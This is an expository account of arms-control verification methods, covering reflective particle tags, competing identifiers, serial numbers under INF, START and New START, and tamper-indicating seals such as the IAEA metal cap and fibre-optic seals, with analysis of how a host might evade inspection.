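A more serious limitation is that the last column describes a comparison with an unrelated tag, whereas a forger tries to copy the enrolled pattern. Suppose a forged tag reproduces 30 per cent of the bright points in every picture, all equally bright. It scores about 30, which passes at a threshold of 20.6 and fails at 41.2. The low threshold protects honest hosts, but it also makes forgery easier, and a figure like 3 × 10²¹ does not measure that effect.

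### Copying the tag and moving it

To copy a tag well, a forger would have to place thousands of flakes in the right positions and at the right tilts. Tilt is harder to match because turning a mirror by one degree turns its reflection by two. A later reader, which attaches to a frame around the tag, detects only flakes within one or two degrees of the right direction, according to Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues (2014) in *Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags*. A slightly crooked flake is dark in the image where it should be bright, and may appear bright under another lamp when it should not.

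Tolk wrote in 1992 that nobody had demonstrated a practical way to copy a properly designed reflective particle tag, and Smartt and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the tag had proved resistant to copying. Both statements come from the laboratory that developed the tag, though Tolk adds that it had undergone extensive adversarial analysis, in which specialists act as cheaters.

Besides checking the score, inspectors use a hand-held microscope to confirm that the flakes have the right size and shape, that the light comes from the flakes, and that the resin shows no sign of tampering. Tolk adds that field inspections become much simpler if inspectors can take some randomly chosen tags home for analysis, and he expects the threat of that analysis to deter most attempts at cheating.

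None of this helps if someone can lift off a genuine tag in one piece and put it on another missile. To prevent that, the resin that holds the flakes in place and glues the tag to the missile has to grip so well that the tag breaks into small pieces when somebody tries to peel it off, which destroys the pattern. In tests with a machine that pulled straight outwards, tags tended to break up well before they came away from the surface.

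Around 2010 a Sandia team tested the bond again on seven materials, including stainless steel, painted metal, circuit boards and microchips. In *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication*, Merkle, Horak and colleagues found that the original recipe, 72 per cent flakes by weight, had the lowest pull strength of the mixtures tested but gave the most consistent results at room temperature. The flakes cast shadows in the resin, so the ultraviolet light hardens it unevenly. Low pull strength isn't necessarily a fault if the break runs through the tag, but it leaves less margin against ordinary knocks.

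The team also tried an epoxy that hardens without a lamp. Those samples usually broke inside the tag, as intended, but on painted steel at −50 °C the paint failed first, so a tag on a painted missile is no harder to move than the paint beneath it.

### The American test programme

The Defense Nuclear Agency hired the contractor BDM in September 1989 to turn laboratory ideas like this one into equipment that inspectors could use. The contract grew from $3.9 million to about $11 million, and the work ran until May 1993. About $1.7 million went to the reflective particle tag. BDM also designed its own tags and seals under the contract, so it was not a neutral judge of the competing designs.

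BDM held the main field test in Albuquerque from 1 to 7 November 1990. Operational personnel made tags on samples of missile material and read them at a workbench. They then read tags on mock-ups in sunlight, under indoor lighting, in darkness and in the cold. The predicted rate of false acceptance was 2 in 100 million, well within the requirement. But false rejections were too common, especially in extreme cold.

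The reading equipment caused part of the trouble. A tag generally scored higher when people read it with the same set that had recorded it, and a follow-up series of 20 readings confirmed this. Changing operators made less difference. This is a problem for a treaty because inspectors would bring different sets to the same missile over the years, and an honest host's risk of a false alarm would depend on which set they brought.

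In the cold, at about −29 °C, the batteries ran flat before the heaters had warmed the equipment enough to work. BDM modified the power supplies, but they still lasted only a short time. It then decided to drop them and have negotiators require the host to provide mains power, which would have let a host prevent a reading by cutting the power.

Separate tests exposed tags to salt fog and fungus. Tags on composite materials had no significant problems, but the scores of tags on bare aluminium and steel fell by more than 15 points as the metal corroded around them.

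On 18 April 1991, four days before follow-up tests were due to begin, the Pentagon's acquisition office ordered work on the tag to stop. BDM had prepared ten prototype systems and was improving two of them. It still got some of its data, because it was developing a more general reader and used it to read reflective particle tags that autumn. Scores were higher and less scattered than in 1990, and the thresholds of 20.6 and 41.2 come from those readings. The agency archived all ten systems. BDM thought that about six months of further work would make them ready to order in quantity.

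START relied instead on serial numbers, which *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes as the unique identifiers in several US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties. Tags did no better in the talks on conventional forces in Europe. In August 1991 BDM advised the agency that tagging most of the tanks and other equipment in active units was impractical and probably impossible to negotiate. It recommended tracking serial numbers when countries destroyed or converted equipment, and using tags only for combat aircraft and attack helicopters.

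Sandia kept working on the tag after the stop order. A second version, RPT-2, replaced the acrylic resin with an equal mixture of two commercial resins. It was simpler to apply, hardened faster, reflected more brightly and was less vulnerable to tampering. After a second field test in April 1992, it was judged better than the original.

### The rivals

A reflective particle tag puts foreign material on the host's missile. The programme also looked at intrinsic tags, which use a pattern the item already has, and several other tags that inspectors could attach. The table compares five of these.

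| Tag | Developer | What the reader measures | Status when BDM finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic (intrinsic) | Pacific Northwest Laboratories | Echoes from inside a composite wall | Archived |
| Acoustic resonance (intrinsic) | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Frequencies at which the object vibrates | Still in development |
| Microscope images of labels | Pacific Northwest Laboratories | Fine surface structure of a printed label | BDM wanted further tests |
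| Diodes | Idaho National Engineering Laboratory | Microwaves that the tag sends back | Returned to Idaho |
| Electronic chip | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Encrypted number | Chip designed but not in production when BDM reviewed it |

#### Ultrasound

Many missile motors have cases of glass or carbon fibre set in epoxy, and the fibres and resin are never arranged the same way twice. To read this ultrasonic tag, a scanner sends sound into the case and records the echoes. One scan covers a square of about 5 centimetres and collects 10,000 echoes. A computer sorts them by depth and compares them with the first scan. Nobody can move the tag to another missile, because it is part of the wall, and the host doesn't have to accept anything glued to its weapon.

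BDM ran nine trials in the summer of 1991 on material from American missiles. Different samples gave clearly different patterns, so false acceptance was unlikely. But in some trials, two scans of the same spot matched as badly as scans of two different samples. When the two groups of scores overlap, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

The main causes were differences between operators and inconsistent positioning of the scanner, and the effect was worst on fibreglass. Engineers could probably have built a better positioning device, but they could do less about the cork and other protective layers on most composite surfaces of American missiles, because ultrasound doesn't get through them. Nobody knew how years of heat and cold would change the pattern, and each material would have needed its own long test. In October 1991 the Pacific Northwest laboratory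 itself recommended putting the hardware on hold or in an archive, and the agency agreed.

#### Resonance

Every solid object has frequencies at which it vibrates most strongly, which is why a cracked glass rings differently from an intact one. Los Alamos used a small loudspeaker or similar device to vibrate an object across a range of frequencies while a sensor recorded its response. A scan took ten seconds or less.

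In July 1992 BDM and Los Alamos collected more than 1,000 sets of readings from 16 missiles and missile stages at Hill Air Force Base in Utah. The readings were the same each time while the sensors stayed in place, but after the team removed and reattached them, the readings varied too much to identify a missile, or even its type, with high confidence. Still, two readings of one missile matched best, readings of two similar missiles somewhat less well, and readings of different types worst.

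This method can detect differences in an object's filling, which a tag on the surface cannot. When the developers compared three nearly identical objects with different fillings, two of them mechanically very similar, the vibrations differed clearly. Hill and colleagues said it was already an excellent tool for examining chemical warheads. If the host swaps the contents but leaves the container and its tag alone, inspectors may learn more from a reading that responds to the filling than from a perfect pattern on the outside.

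#### Labels and diodes

The microscope system used the fine surface structure of an ordinary printed label, such as a barcode, as its pattern. It was simple and cheap, but an inspector compared the two images by eye and some differences were very subtle, so BDM recommended an objective method of comparison. Bauder's second rule also applies, since the pattern is a surface feature and a forger can in principle reproduce it.

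The diode tag was a small network of semiconductor parts on a ceramic plate. When a reader sent microwaves at it, the diodes returned a complicated signal at multiples of the original frequency. The signal changed so much with temperature that none of the comparison methods BDM tried worked. Someone might also remove the hard ceramic plate whole and put it on another missile. BDM tried gluing the diodes straight onto the surface to make the tag harder to move, but the signal became weaker and was just as sensitive to temperature.

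The reflective particle tag avoids this conflict between a good signal and a good bond because the same resin serves both purposes.

The company MIKOS offered a mosaic tag that inspectors could check by laying a transparency of the original over it. The company refused to give BDM the data needed to judge how easily the tag could be counterfeited, so BDM concluded only that it might be cheap and might work.

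#### Electronic chips

Livermore's chip stored an identity protected by three rounds of encryption. A sensor was meant to detect if the chip moved, even by less than a hundredth of a millimetre. BDM also surveyed commercial chips for tracking stock, which were cheap and quick to read and had codes that were impractical to guess. One had an access code with 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, so a thief trying 100 a second would need billions of years to try them all.

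The weak point was the link between the chip and the missile. Tampering with a reflective particle tag causes damage that shows in its pattern, but the data in a chip has no physical connection to the surface under it, so somebody might move the chip or copy its data to another without leaving a mark. Most commercial chips were held in place only by an adhesive or a simple fastening. Their makers told BDM that too few customers wanted tamper protection to justify the cost. Intelligence agencies also worried that a foreign chip on a missile might secretly collect data.

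Livermore's sensor addressed the first problem, but the version BDM reviewed had no battery, so it could not record when someone had tampered with it. BDM also did not get to see the results of an internal exercise in which specialists tried to defeat the chip. A later idea, the physical unclonable function, takes a chip's identity from random variation in its circuits, much as a reflective particle tag does from its flakes.

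BDM was fairly optimistic about chips for large numbers of less sensitive items, where low cost and speed matter more. Its report treated this as a different market from START, in which each side worried about a few very valuable weapons and demanded very high confidence.

### Readers that do not touch the tag

The reflective particle tag outlasted most of these rivals, and Sandia's later work mainly made it easier to read. The contact reader now has four lamps instead of 20, and it locks onto a frame around the tag so it always sits in the same position. A strip in the middle of the tag encodes the tag's number, which lets the software find the right reference pictures.

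Merkle and colleagues tested a laptop-based prototype 1,543 times on three tags. It completed the reading in 86 per cent of the trials and recognized the right tag in all of those. Nearly three quarters of the failures happened because the software could not read the printed label, and none came from poor alignment. These results are more encouraging for the optics than for the rest of the system. The trials are also far from proving a one-in-a-million error rate, because about 1,300 successful readings can rule out only a false rejection rate above roughly 1 in 440.

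The frame needs a flat surface, so it doesn't suit the curved cylinders that hold uranium for enrichment, and some hosts do not want a foreign inspector to touch the item at all. Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, in *Passive Optical Tag for Complex Geometric Applications with Non-Contact Reader*, therefore proposed a reader that an inspector holds above the tag. Because the inspector's hand is unsteady, this reader has to tolerate larger errors of position and tilt, which might also let a less accurate counterfeit pass. They planned to compensate with a sharper camera that records the shape of each flake, and they considered adding flakes of different colours.

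The prototype that Smartt and colleagues described in 2014 works from about 10 centimetres away. On the screen, the inspector sees a pair of crosshairs and a marker like the bubble in a spirit level. When these line up well enough, the camera takes about 100 pictures in roughly a second while three lamps flash in turn. The software keeps the best four for each lamp and looks for small details that appear in both the new and old pictures.

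In 24 comparisons on two tags, between about 8 and 36 per cent of the details matched when the tag was the right one. With a different tag, almost nothing matched. The team set the threshold for accepting a tag at 5 per cent, which it called arbitrary. Under one lamp, one of the tags never matched on more than about 13 per cent of details and once fell below 8. Those scores are close enough to the threshold that a genuine tag might be rejected, and two tags are too few to estimate how often that would happen. The team tested only genuine tags, not deliberate copies.

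To judge whether the new reader had made forgery easier, the team compared the information that each reader collects:

| | Contact reader | Handheld reader |
|---|---|---|
| Lamps | 4 | 3 |
| Tolerance for the tilt of a flake | ±1.7 degrees | ±6 degrees |
| Precision in locating a flake | ±6.7 micrometres | ±3.4 micrometres |
| Points that describe a flake's outline | 16 | 25 |

The new handheld reader is about 3.5 times more tolerant of a wrong tilt, but for the same reason it detects about 12 times as many flakes, and these two effects cancel in the team's formula. It also locates each flake about twice as precisely and records its outline in about one and a half times as much detail, so the formula's estimate is about three times better for the new reader. Smartt and colleagues call this estimate very rough and note that no formula gives an absolute level of security, since that depends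 on how hard a copy is to make. The cancellation is doubtful because it treats many flakes with loosely measured tilt as equal to a few with precisely measured tilt. If tilt is the hardest thing for a forger to get right, the looser tolerance matters more than the formula implies.

In September 2018, Sandia applied for a patent, *Non-contact rapid reader system for reflective particle tags*. Its more recent work on random patterns uses a different material. *R&D 100 Winners protecting nuclear materials* (Rock-Torcivia, November 2025) reports an industry award for a Sandia container made of coloured water beads sealed in epoxy. If air gets in, the beads irreversibly turn black. Sandia News describes the material as having "inherent unique identification", presumably because the colours are arranged differently each time.

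This comes close to what Tolk had suggested in 1992. He thought that transfer would be virtually impossible if a container's own wall held a random pattern, since there would be no separate tag to remove. He also recognized that this is often impractical when the other side makes the item or when the item already exists. Inspectors could ask for a bead container around a new fuel canister or measuring instrument, but a missile already in service would still need an attached tag.

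## Serial numbers on missiles under INF, START and New START

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF) banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, whose range exceeded the treaty's upper limit of 5,500 kilometres. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike from the outside. The Votkinsk Machine Building Plant near the Ural Mountains built both missiles, and both travelled in closed canisters. An SS-20 could have left the plant with the papers of an SS-25, and a satellite image would have shown only a long canister.

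### The gates of Votkinsk

The treaty let a country keep building a permitted missile with one stage that looked like a stage of a banned one, but the other side could then station inspectors at the plant that assembled it. This is portal monitoring, the permanent inspection of everything that leaves a site through its gates. A White House summary held by the Reagan Library lists these resident inspectors alongside short-notice visits to other sites, which the treaty allowed during the three years of reductions and for ten years afterwards.

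Lifflander (2012) recounts that thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in June 1988 to watch the Hercules plant, which made the Pershing II missile. They inspected every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile. The Americans chose to monitor Votkinsk, which was then closed to foreigners.

Measuring vehicles was not enough at Votkinsk, which went on producing SS-25s. These missiles were also long enough to arouse suspicion, so the monitors used X-ray equipment at the gate to find out what was inside a canister without opening it. The scanning did not begin smoothly. Someone who served at the post recalled in The Moscow Times (2015) that the Americans classed an incident there as an "ambiguity" under the treaty, a milder term than "violation". Defence officials from both countries arrived the following week, and by the end of the month the monitors were scanning missiles.

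An X-ray image can show what type of missile is in a canister, which is enough to verify a ban, but it does not show which individual missile it is. Portal monitoring also gives no information about what happens to the canister after it leaves the site.

### Factory numbers under START

START limited mobile missiles instead of banning them, so knowing a missile's type was not enough. Annex 6 of its inspection rules, published as the U.S. State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, gave each of these missiles a unique identifier, defined as a "non-repeating alpha-numeric production number" that the inspected party applies with its own technology. The negotiators meant the factory's usual serial number. Soviet negotiators said their serial number might be part of a longer number and that they would cover up the rest.

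An inspector can check such a number without a special reader. But nothing in the number itself makes it hard to copy, since the host puts it on the missile.

The rule applied only to intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) for mobile launchers, because missiles that move by road or rail can be counted twice. Silos do not move, so they can be counted by satellite. The two SALT agreements of the 1970s relied only on satellites and other intelligence sources (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). On the Soviet side, the numbers went on the SS-24 and the SS-25. The American Peacekeeper did not use a canister, so its number went on the first stage.

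For canistered missiles that already existed when the two presidents signed the treaty in July 1991, the annex required the host to number only the canister. For those that left the factory later, the host had to number both the canister and the first stage, and declare which stage belonged to which canister. The annex did not allow the host to change these numbers afterwards.

The Soviet side sought the exception for older missiles. Its negotiators said that they were not very certain of the numbers on those first stages, and that opening every canister to read them would be an unacceptable burden. That may well have been true, but the exception meant that when the treaty began, inspectors could identify a whole generation of missiles only by their canisters.

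The host had to hand over the serial numbers of existing missiles within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force (5 December 1994, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian), and those of new missiles within five days of production. Inspectors could then read the numbers when they checked the host's data at a base, when missiles came back from exercises, during eliminations and at the factory gate. A host official chose where the inspectors read from, but had to pick a place that allowed an accurate reading. If part of the launcher hid a number, the host had to repeat it where inspectors could see it.

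None of this physically prevents the host with 110 missiles from painting ten legal numbers on its ten extra ones. START's main protection against that was still monitoring at factory gates. American monitors could stay at Votkinsk and had the right to watch Pavlograd, where the SS-24 was assembled, while Soviet monitors could watch a plant in Utah where the accountable stage of the Peacekeeper was assembled. Since the host declared a number for every mobile missile that passed a monitored gate, ten extra missiles would have had to come from an undeclared plant or from a stock the host hid before monitoring began.

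### One missile from the gate to the scrapyard

Annex 6 addresses swaps of a canister's contents by pairing the missile stage with the canister. To see how far this works, suppose Votkinsk builds an SS-25 in 1995 with the invented numbers C-40 on its canister and S-17 on its first stage.

At least 30 minutes before anything large enough to hold a missile reaches the gate, the host must declare what it is. The host must also give the monitors both numbers before the missile leaves. The monitors read C-40 on the canister, but they may read S-17 only if it is visible without opening the canister. Otherwise they take the pairing on trust. The declaration still commits the host, because American records now list S-17 as the missile in C-40, and the host cannot later change that entry to match whatever missile is inside.

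A year later, an inspector finds C-40 at a missile base. The U.S. State Department's *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects* sets out the rules for this visit. If the host declares that a canister contains a missile, inspectors may look at it and measure its outside, but in effect they can inspect it no further. They can open a canister only if the host declares that it is empty. This makes sense for finding undeclared missiles, because a host hiding one would declare its canister empty. But a host that has swapped the contents of C-40 can declare that it contains a missile, and the inspectors will see the correct number on a canister of the correct size.

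Inspectors could not always take even the outside measurement. According to a 2005 State Department report on Russian compliance, Russia violated START by preventing inspectors from measuring the canisters of SS-24s inside their rail launchers. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute, cites the report in *New START* (2010), a critique of the later treaty.

Inspectors are more likely to detect a swap if they choose this missile for a warhead inspection, which checks that it carries no more warheads than the treaty attributes to its type. The host uncovers the front section of the missile, though it may cover the warheads, and the inspectors have up to 15 minutes to look. If the canister is empty or holds a crude dummy, they discover the swap. If it holds another SS-25, the front section looks as it should, and the inspectors don't see the serial number because it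 is on the first stage, at the other end.

Inspectors can compare the two numbers again only when the host eliminates the missile. The host takes the missile out of its canister, and the inspectors read the number on the first stage and check it against their list. If canister C-40 contains a stage numbered S-88, the host has changed the contents at some point.

A careful host has several ways around this check. The simplest is to put the original missile back in time. The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* requires inspectors who want to attend an elimination to give at least 72 hours' notice and name the site. Before a warhead inspection, they give only 16 hours' notice of their arrival and name the base between four and 24 hours after they are due to land. The host therefore has more time to prepare for an elimination, where inspectors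 could discover that one SS-25 had been swapped for another. The host also decides which missiles to eliminate.

The host could also put the number S-17 on the substitute. Unlike with a reflective particle tag, the inspecting party has no picture of the original marking that would reveal the copy. Or the host could fire the substitute in a flight test, since Annex 6 does not list test launches among the occasions for reading the number. For missiles built before the treaty, the host needs none of these tricks, because those missiles have no declared stage number.

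The pairing still makes cheating harder. A swap can't be permanent unless the host also forges the stage number, and a host that intends to swap the missiles back has to keep the original intact, keep track of it and return it to the right canister. When the host eliminates C-40, it needs another canister to hide the secret missile. A seal on the canister would have given better protection because it would have recorded that the canister had been opened.

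### What became of the American tags

The United States had been preparing a much stronger identifier, the reflective particle tag that the Soviet delegation saw in 1989. Sandia had begun work on it in the mid-1980s. Fuller (2006), who managed the Energy Department's work on tags in the early 1990s, reports in *US START TID Development Program* that the Livermore laboratory defeated the first version in 1988 or 1989, in a test for the American military's Joint Staff. Tolk's 1992 claim that nobody had shown a practical way to copy a properly designed tag may still be correct if it refers to the improved version.

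Fuller thinks the embarrassment probably helped the programme's budget. The government spent about $30 million over six years. For most designs, one laboratory developed the tag and another tried to defeat it. The engineers assumed that a cheater would have an unlimited budget and that no inspectors would be permanently on site. They also ruled out hidden features, although Fetter and Garwin had thought a few secrets would make copying harder. A tag passed only if nobody could counterfeit it, or remove it without damaging the missile.

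Two designs survived, the improved particle tag and the ultrasonic reading of a missile's own wall. According to Fuller, a committee led by the Defense Department accepted both in 1991 and 1992, and the department made several copies of each system and began training inspectors. This does not fit well with the contractor's account, by Hill and colleagues, that the Defense Nuclear Agency shelved the ultrasonic tag on the advice of the laboratory that built it. The contractor's account is probably more reliable on this point, because Fuller was looking back after some 15 years. Both accounts describe the particle tag as close to usable.

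The treaty nevertheless used serial numbers that the host supplied and applied. Fuller writes that the high-technology tags were "sacrificed" in the final phase of negotiations under President George H. W. Bush. He also notes that the drafters avoided specifying how inspectors would examine an identifier. Annex 6 gives inspectors only the right to "read the data from" it, which is enough for a serial number but would hardly cover pressing an optical reader against a missile.

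Fuller does not know why this happened. He considers it plausible that one or both governments found the tags too complicated or intrusive, and equally plausible that the reason was American political expediency. He adds that agencies on the committee were protecting their own interests, which were often not obvious to the scientists.

Tagging was still unresolved in September 1990, according to *Memorandum From Arnold Kanter of the National Security Council Staff*, which was written to prepare the president's national security adviser for a meeting on START. The memo details about six disputes, including the number of Soviet Backfire bombers and the treatment of British missiles. Tagging appears near the end, in a list of open questions about missiles not in service. Kanter wrote that officials needed to define those questions better before their superiors took them up.

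According to the Office of the Historian, early in 1991, after the Gulf War and with the Soviet economy in steep decline, Bush told his team to move quickly towards an agreement in time for a summer summit. The Pentagon ordered a stop to work on the particle tag on 18 April, and the presidents signed the treaty on 31 July. The tag needed foreign resin on Soviet missiles, a reader, reference images and agreed error rates, which may have been too much to arrange on that schedule. This is an inference from the dates, as neither Kanter nor Fuller documents a decision or a reason for it.

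Serial numbers avoided most of the disputes over foreign devices and their designs. Fuller reports that technologists in the American programme believed a tag applied by the inspecting party would be more reliable and secure. Under START, the parties gave up that security and relied on the factory monitors to make up for some of the loss.

### One number on every missile

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, extended the use of serial numbers. Under its *Annex on Inspection Activities*, every ICBM, submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) and heavy bomber had to carry a unique identifier, whether old or new, mobile or not. The inspected party still applied the number with its own technology.

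START had paired two different numbers, but New START used one, which the host placed on the first stage and repeated on the canister or container. For a missile in service, the host also repeated it on or near the launcher. An inspector who found 4711 on a canister and 4712 on the stage inside would see the mismatch without consulting a list. The annex contained no exception for old missiles.

| | START (signed 1991) | New START (signed 2010) |
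|---|---|---|
| Items with a number | ICBMs for mobile launchers | All ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers |
| New missile in a canister | Separate numbers on stage and canister, declared as a pair | Same number on stage, canister and launcher |
| Old missile in a canister | Number on canister only | Same rule as for new missiles |
| Missiles in service that inspectors may read | Mobile ICBMs, outside silos | The missile they choose for a warhead inspection |
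| Missiles leaving the factory | Permanent monitors at the gate | 48 hours' notice before a missile leaves Votkinsk |
| Elimination | Inspectors can read the stage when the missile leaves its canister | Inspectors can read the remains on display |

More missiles had numbers under New START, but the fourth row shows that inspectors lost access to some of them. On a visit to a base with missiles in service, they could read only the numbers of the missile they had chosen for the warhead inspection and of all the missiles on site that were not in service. The treaty allowed ten such visits a year, including those to submarine and bomber bases, and up to 700 missiles and bombers in service, so most numbers on missiles in service would have gone unread in any given year.

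Each number also had a declared location, which made duplicates easier to detect. In the example of tanks with duplicate painted numbers, inspectors had to find both copies. Under New START, each side notified the other when it moved a missile, so if the list showed number 4711 at one base and an inspector read it at another, that single reading would have raised a serious question. A host with ten extra missiles would have had to keep them away from declared bases or make sure inspectors never chose one.

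Swapped contents remained difficult to detect. For a missile in service, inspectors could usually read only the copy of the serial number on or near the launcher. The host could exchange the missile, or even the whole canister, and that copy would still show the expected number. Inspectors could read the number on the first stage itself mainly after the missile had been eliminated.

The warhead inspections gave some protection, as they had under START. Suppose that 100 mobile missiles are in service and ten of their canisters hold dummies, because the host has moved the real missiles to a secret site. If inspectors spend all of a year's ten visits on these missiles and choose one at random each time, their chance of finding at least one dummy is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. The actual chance would be lower, because inspectors would use some visits on submarines and bombers. If the ten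 canisters instead hold undeclared missiles of the right type, with the declared number of warheads, inspectors would not detect the substitution.

### The argument over New START

In June 2010, while the Senate was considering New START, the Heritage Foundation's working group argued that the treaty had abandoned most of what made START verifiable, especially for mobile missiles. It most regretted the loss of the monitors at Votkinsk, who had made it possible to count exactly how many mobile missiles left the plant. It said that data exchanges only provide claims that someone still has to verify, and that no cheater would declare what it meant to hide.

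The next month, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group that supports arms control, replied in *Verification of New START* (2010). It pointed out that the George W. Bush administration had agreed to end the monitoring and that Russia had rebuffed American attempts to restore it. New START instead required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that American satellites could watch. The group expected that the serial numbers, notices of movement and visits to bases would allow the United States to track Russia's mobile missiles and detect any militarily significant violation.

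The critics have the better argument about the factory. A notice gives satellites a chance to confirm a missile that Russia has announced, but the danger is a missile that Russia doesn't announce. A serial number doesn't help with an item that never enters the list, and satellites don't watch the factory gate continuously, as a permanent guard would. The Heritage group also had a precedent. According to the State Department's 2005 report, Russia had failed to declare some road-mobile launchers when they first left their production plant, and had moved them to an undeclared area more than 60 miles away. These were launchers, not missiles, and American officials did find out about them.

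The critics also noted that inspections had fallen from 28 a year under START to 18 under New START. The Union of Concerned Scientists answered that each of the ten visits to bases with weapons in service now combined two inspections that START had kept separate, so these ten and the eight single visits equaled 28 START inspections. The inspectors also had only 35 Russian sites to cover, down from about 70 under START. This reply is convincing about the amount of inspection, but it does not answer the complaint about warning time. The host now had 24 hours to prepare a named site for inspectors, compared with nine under START.

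#### Could Russia show the same scrap twice?

The Heritage group's most interesting objection about substitution concerned how missiles were eliminated. Under START, inspectors could watch the host destroy a mobile missile. Under New START, they saw only the remains, twice a year, and the host had to display only about half of the year's total. The group feared that Russia could use the same debris in more than one display and so appear to have destroyed missiles that still existed.

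The critique does not mention unique identifiers, which are directly relevant to it. New START's annex gave inspectors the right to read the identifier on an eliminated solid-fuel missile. If Russia showed the remains of missile 4711 in spring and again in autumn, inspectors would find a number they had already crossed off.

That is an obstacle only to a careless cheater. Russia applied the numbers itself, and inspectors could not tell an original number from one Russia had recently added to old debris. A reflective particle tag would have made a difference if it had survived the destruction of the missile.

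The rule about half the total leaves a larger gap. If Russia planned to eliminate 40 missiles in a year, it would have to display the remains of about 20, in two groups of ten. For the other 20, inspectors would have the notification and any satellite imagery, but no serial numbers to check. A country that wanted to keep a few missiles would do better to report them as eliminated among those 20 than to forge serial numbers on scrap.

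### After the treaties

None of the three treaties is in force today. The INF treaty collapsed in 2019, after each side accused the other of violations and their joint commission failed to resolve the dispute. Mayhew and colleagues conclude from this that governments should raise such concerns early and, where possible, in private, before they become public positions. By contrast, officials on site had settled the quarrel over scanning at Votkinsk within weeks.

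START expired in December 2009. New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In April 2026 Mayhew and colleagues wrote that nothing had replaced it. Without a successor, the United States and Russia have no treaty obligation to give each other their missiles' serial numbers, and neither has the right to send inspectors to read them.

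## How seals show that something was opened

With the kind of seal that START's canisters lacked, nobody should be able to open the loop or cover and restore it without leaving a trace, or to replace the seal with a new one unnoticed.

The foil under the lid of a medicine bottle meets only the first condition. A torn foil shows that someone has reached the pills, but anyone with a supply of the same foil could replace it, and the buyer has no record of the original to compare it with. In *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, White, Parada and colleagues (2024) use the bottle as an everyday example of a seal and say that no loop seal on the open market meets the IAEA's requirements. The agency wants each seal to have an identity that an inspector can measure but nobody can reproduce.

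The 2011 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* treats the container, the wire or other fastening, and the seal as three parts of one barrier, and says that inspectors must examine all of them. An intact seal on a lid proves little if someone has cut through the container wall. For some containers, the agency therefore also maps the closing weld with a laser when the container enters service, then scans it again later and compares the two maps.

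### The metal cap seal

The IAEA's standard seal, which dates from the 1960s, is a coin-sized copper and brass capsule that closes a loop of ordinary multistrand wire. Before issuing a seal, staff scratch its inner surfaces, melt a little solder onto them and photograph the result. These marks differ on every seal, so the photograph serves as the enrolment record.

At the site, the inspector passes the wire around the item, threads it into the base and snaps on a double copper cap. On a later visit, according to a 2022 IAEA article, the inspector checks the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the whole seal to headquarters in Vienna. Staff there open it and compare the marks with the photograph.

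Matching the marks is fairly straightforward, but looking for signs of opening is less so. Heidi Smartt of Sandia told the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that staff touch, feel and study each seal for anything worrying, a process she called "relatively subjective". The materials cost perhaps a dollar, but the examinations occupy about two employees. They also take place after the inspector has left the site. By the time a mismatch in the marks shows that someone replaced the seal, the inspector may have put a new one on a container whose contents have changed.

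In 2011 the agency hoped to modernize the old seal. It planned to identify the metal by laser and to check the wire for breaks with a probe that induces electric currents in it. In 2020 it published about 40 requirements for a new passive loop seal (one without a power supply), and it developed such a seal itself.

The field verifiable passive seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, with patterns etched into its surfaces. The inspector attaches it without tools and takes three reference photographs with a handheld reader. Software stores them with the place, the time and the inspector's name. At the next visit the inspector photographs the seal again, and the reader compares the new photographs with the reference photographs on the spot.

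So enrolment now takes place at the site, with the seal already closed around the item. A member of the project team said in an IAEA report that the reader makes tampering "immediately obvious", but this is a developer's description, not a measured detection rate. The IAEA planned to expand use of the seal from 2023 and eventually replace all metal cap seals with it.

#### Seals that need no reader

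Sandia tried to make tampering visible to the naked eye. Its Puck is a loop seal about 3 centimetres across, filled with the coloured beads described earlier, which identify the seal and turn black when exposed to air.

The prototypes raised too many false alarms. White and colleagues built 83 for testing. One turned black after leaving the oxygen-free chamber where the team had assembled it, and four more turned black when the team inserted the wire, so 6 per cent failed before any seal had reached a container. The others darkened slowly, and after three or four months at room temperature some were dark enough for an inspector to suspect tampering.

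The team then built 85 more Pucks in 17 variants and traced the fault to the soft plugs through which the wire passes. No variant with plugs aged much better, and a Puck without plugs cannot hold a wire. The IAEA had asked for a seal that could withstand temperatures from −50 to +150 °C for up to three years. Aged Pucks still turned black within two hours when the team drilled into them, so they could still reveal a breach. But an inspector who found a dark Puck would have to decide whether age or an intruder had darkened it.

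Inspectors can hardly handle a wire seal under water, so the IAEA replaces one bolt of a submerged container's lid with a special one. This bolt contains a random arrangement of metal discs and a part that breaks when anyone tries to remove the bolt. An ultrasonic probe records the echoes at installation and again at each check. Because the discs are separate from the breakable part, inspectors can still identify the bolt after that part breaks.

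### Optical fibres in the loop

An optical fibre gives the inspector more evidence than a metal wire does, because cutting the fibre changes the light that comes out of its end. The IAEA's COBRA seal has a loop of many thin plastic fibres whose ends meet in the seal's body. Closing the body cuts some of them at random. The inspector shines a light through the loop, photographs the pattern at the fibre ends, and compares the photograph with a new one on the next visit.

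Sandia's Python was a fibre seal for missiles, stronger than the lab's earlier ones, which had protected less valuable objects against less capable intruders. Its cable held 64 plastic fibres in a transparent sheath. The fibres changed position relative to one another along the cable, so anyone who cut it would have trouble matching up the ends. The enrolment record was to include both the fibres' light pattern and the patch of reflective particles on the seal's body.

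Inspectors still had to check the whole cable for repairs. If they couldn't see all of it, they would replace the seal and send the old one to a laboratory.

Sandia also wanted the cable to be made by a special process and available only to the American government. That would have made counterfeiting harder, but Hill and colleagues noted that a treaty would raise questions of reciprocity. The Soviet side would probably have objected to a seal that only the United States could make.

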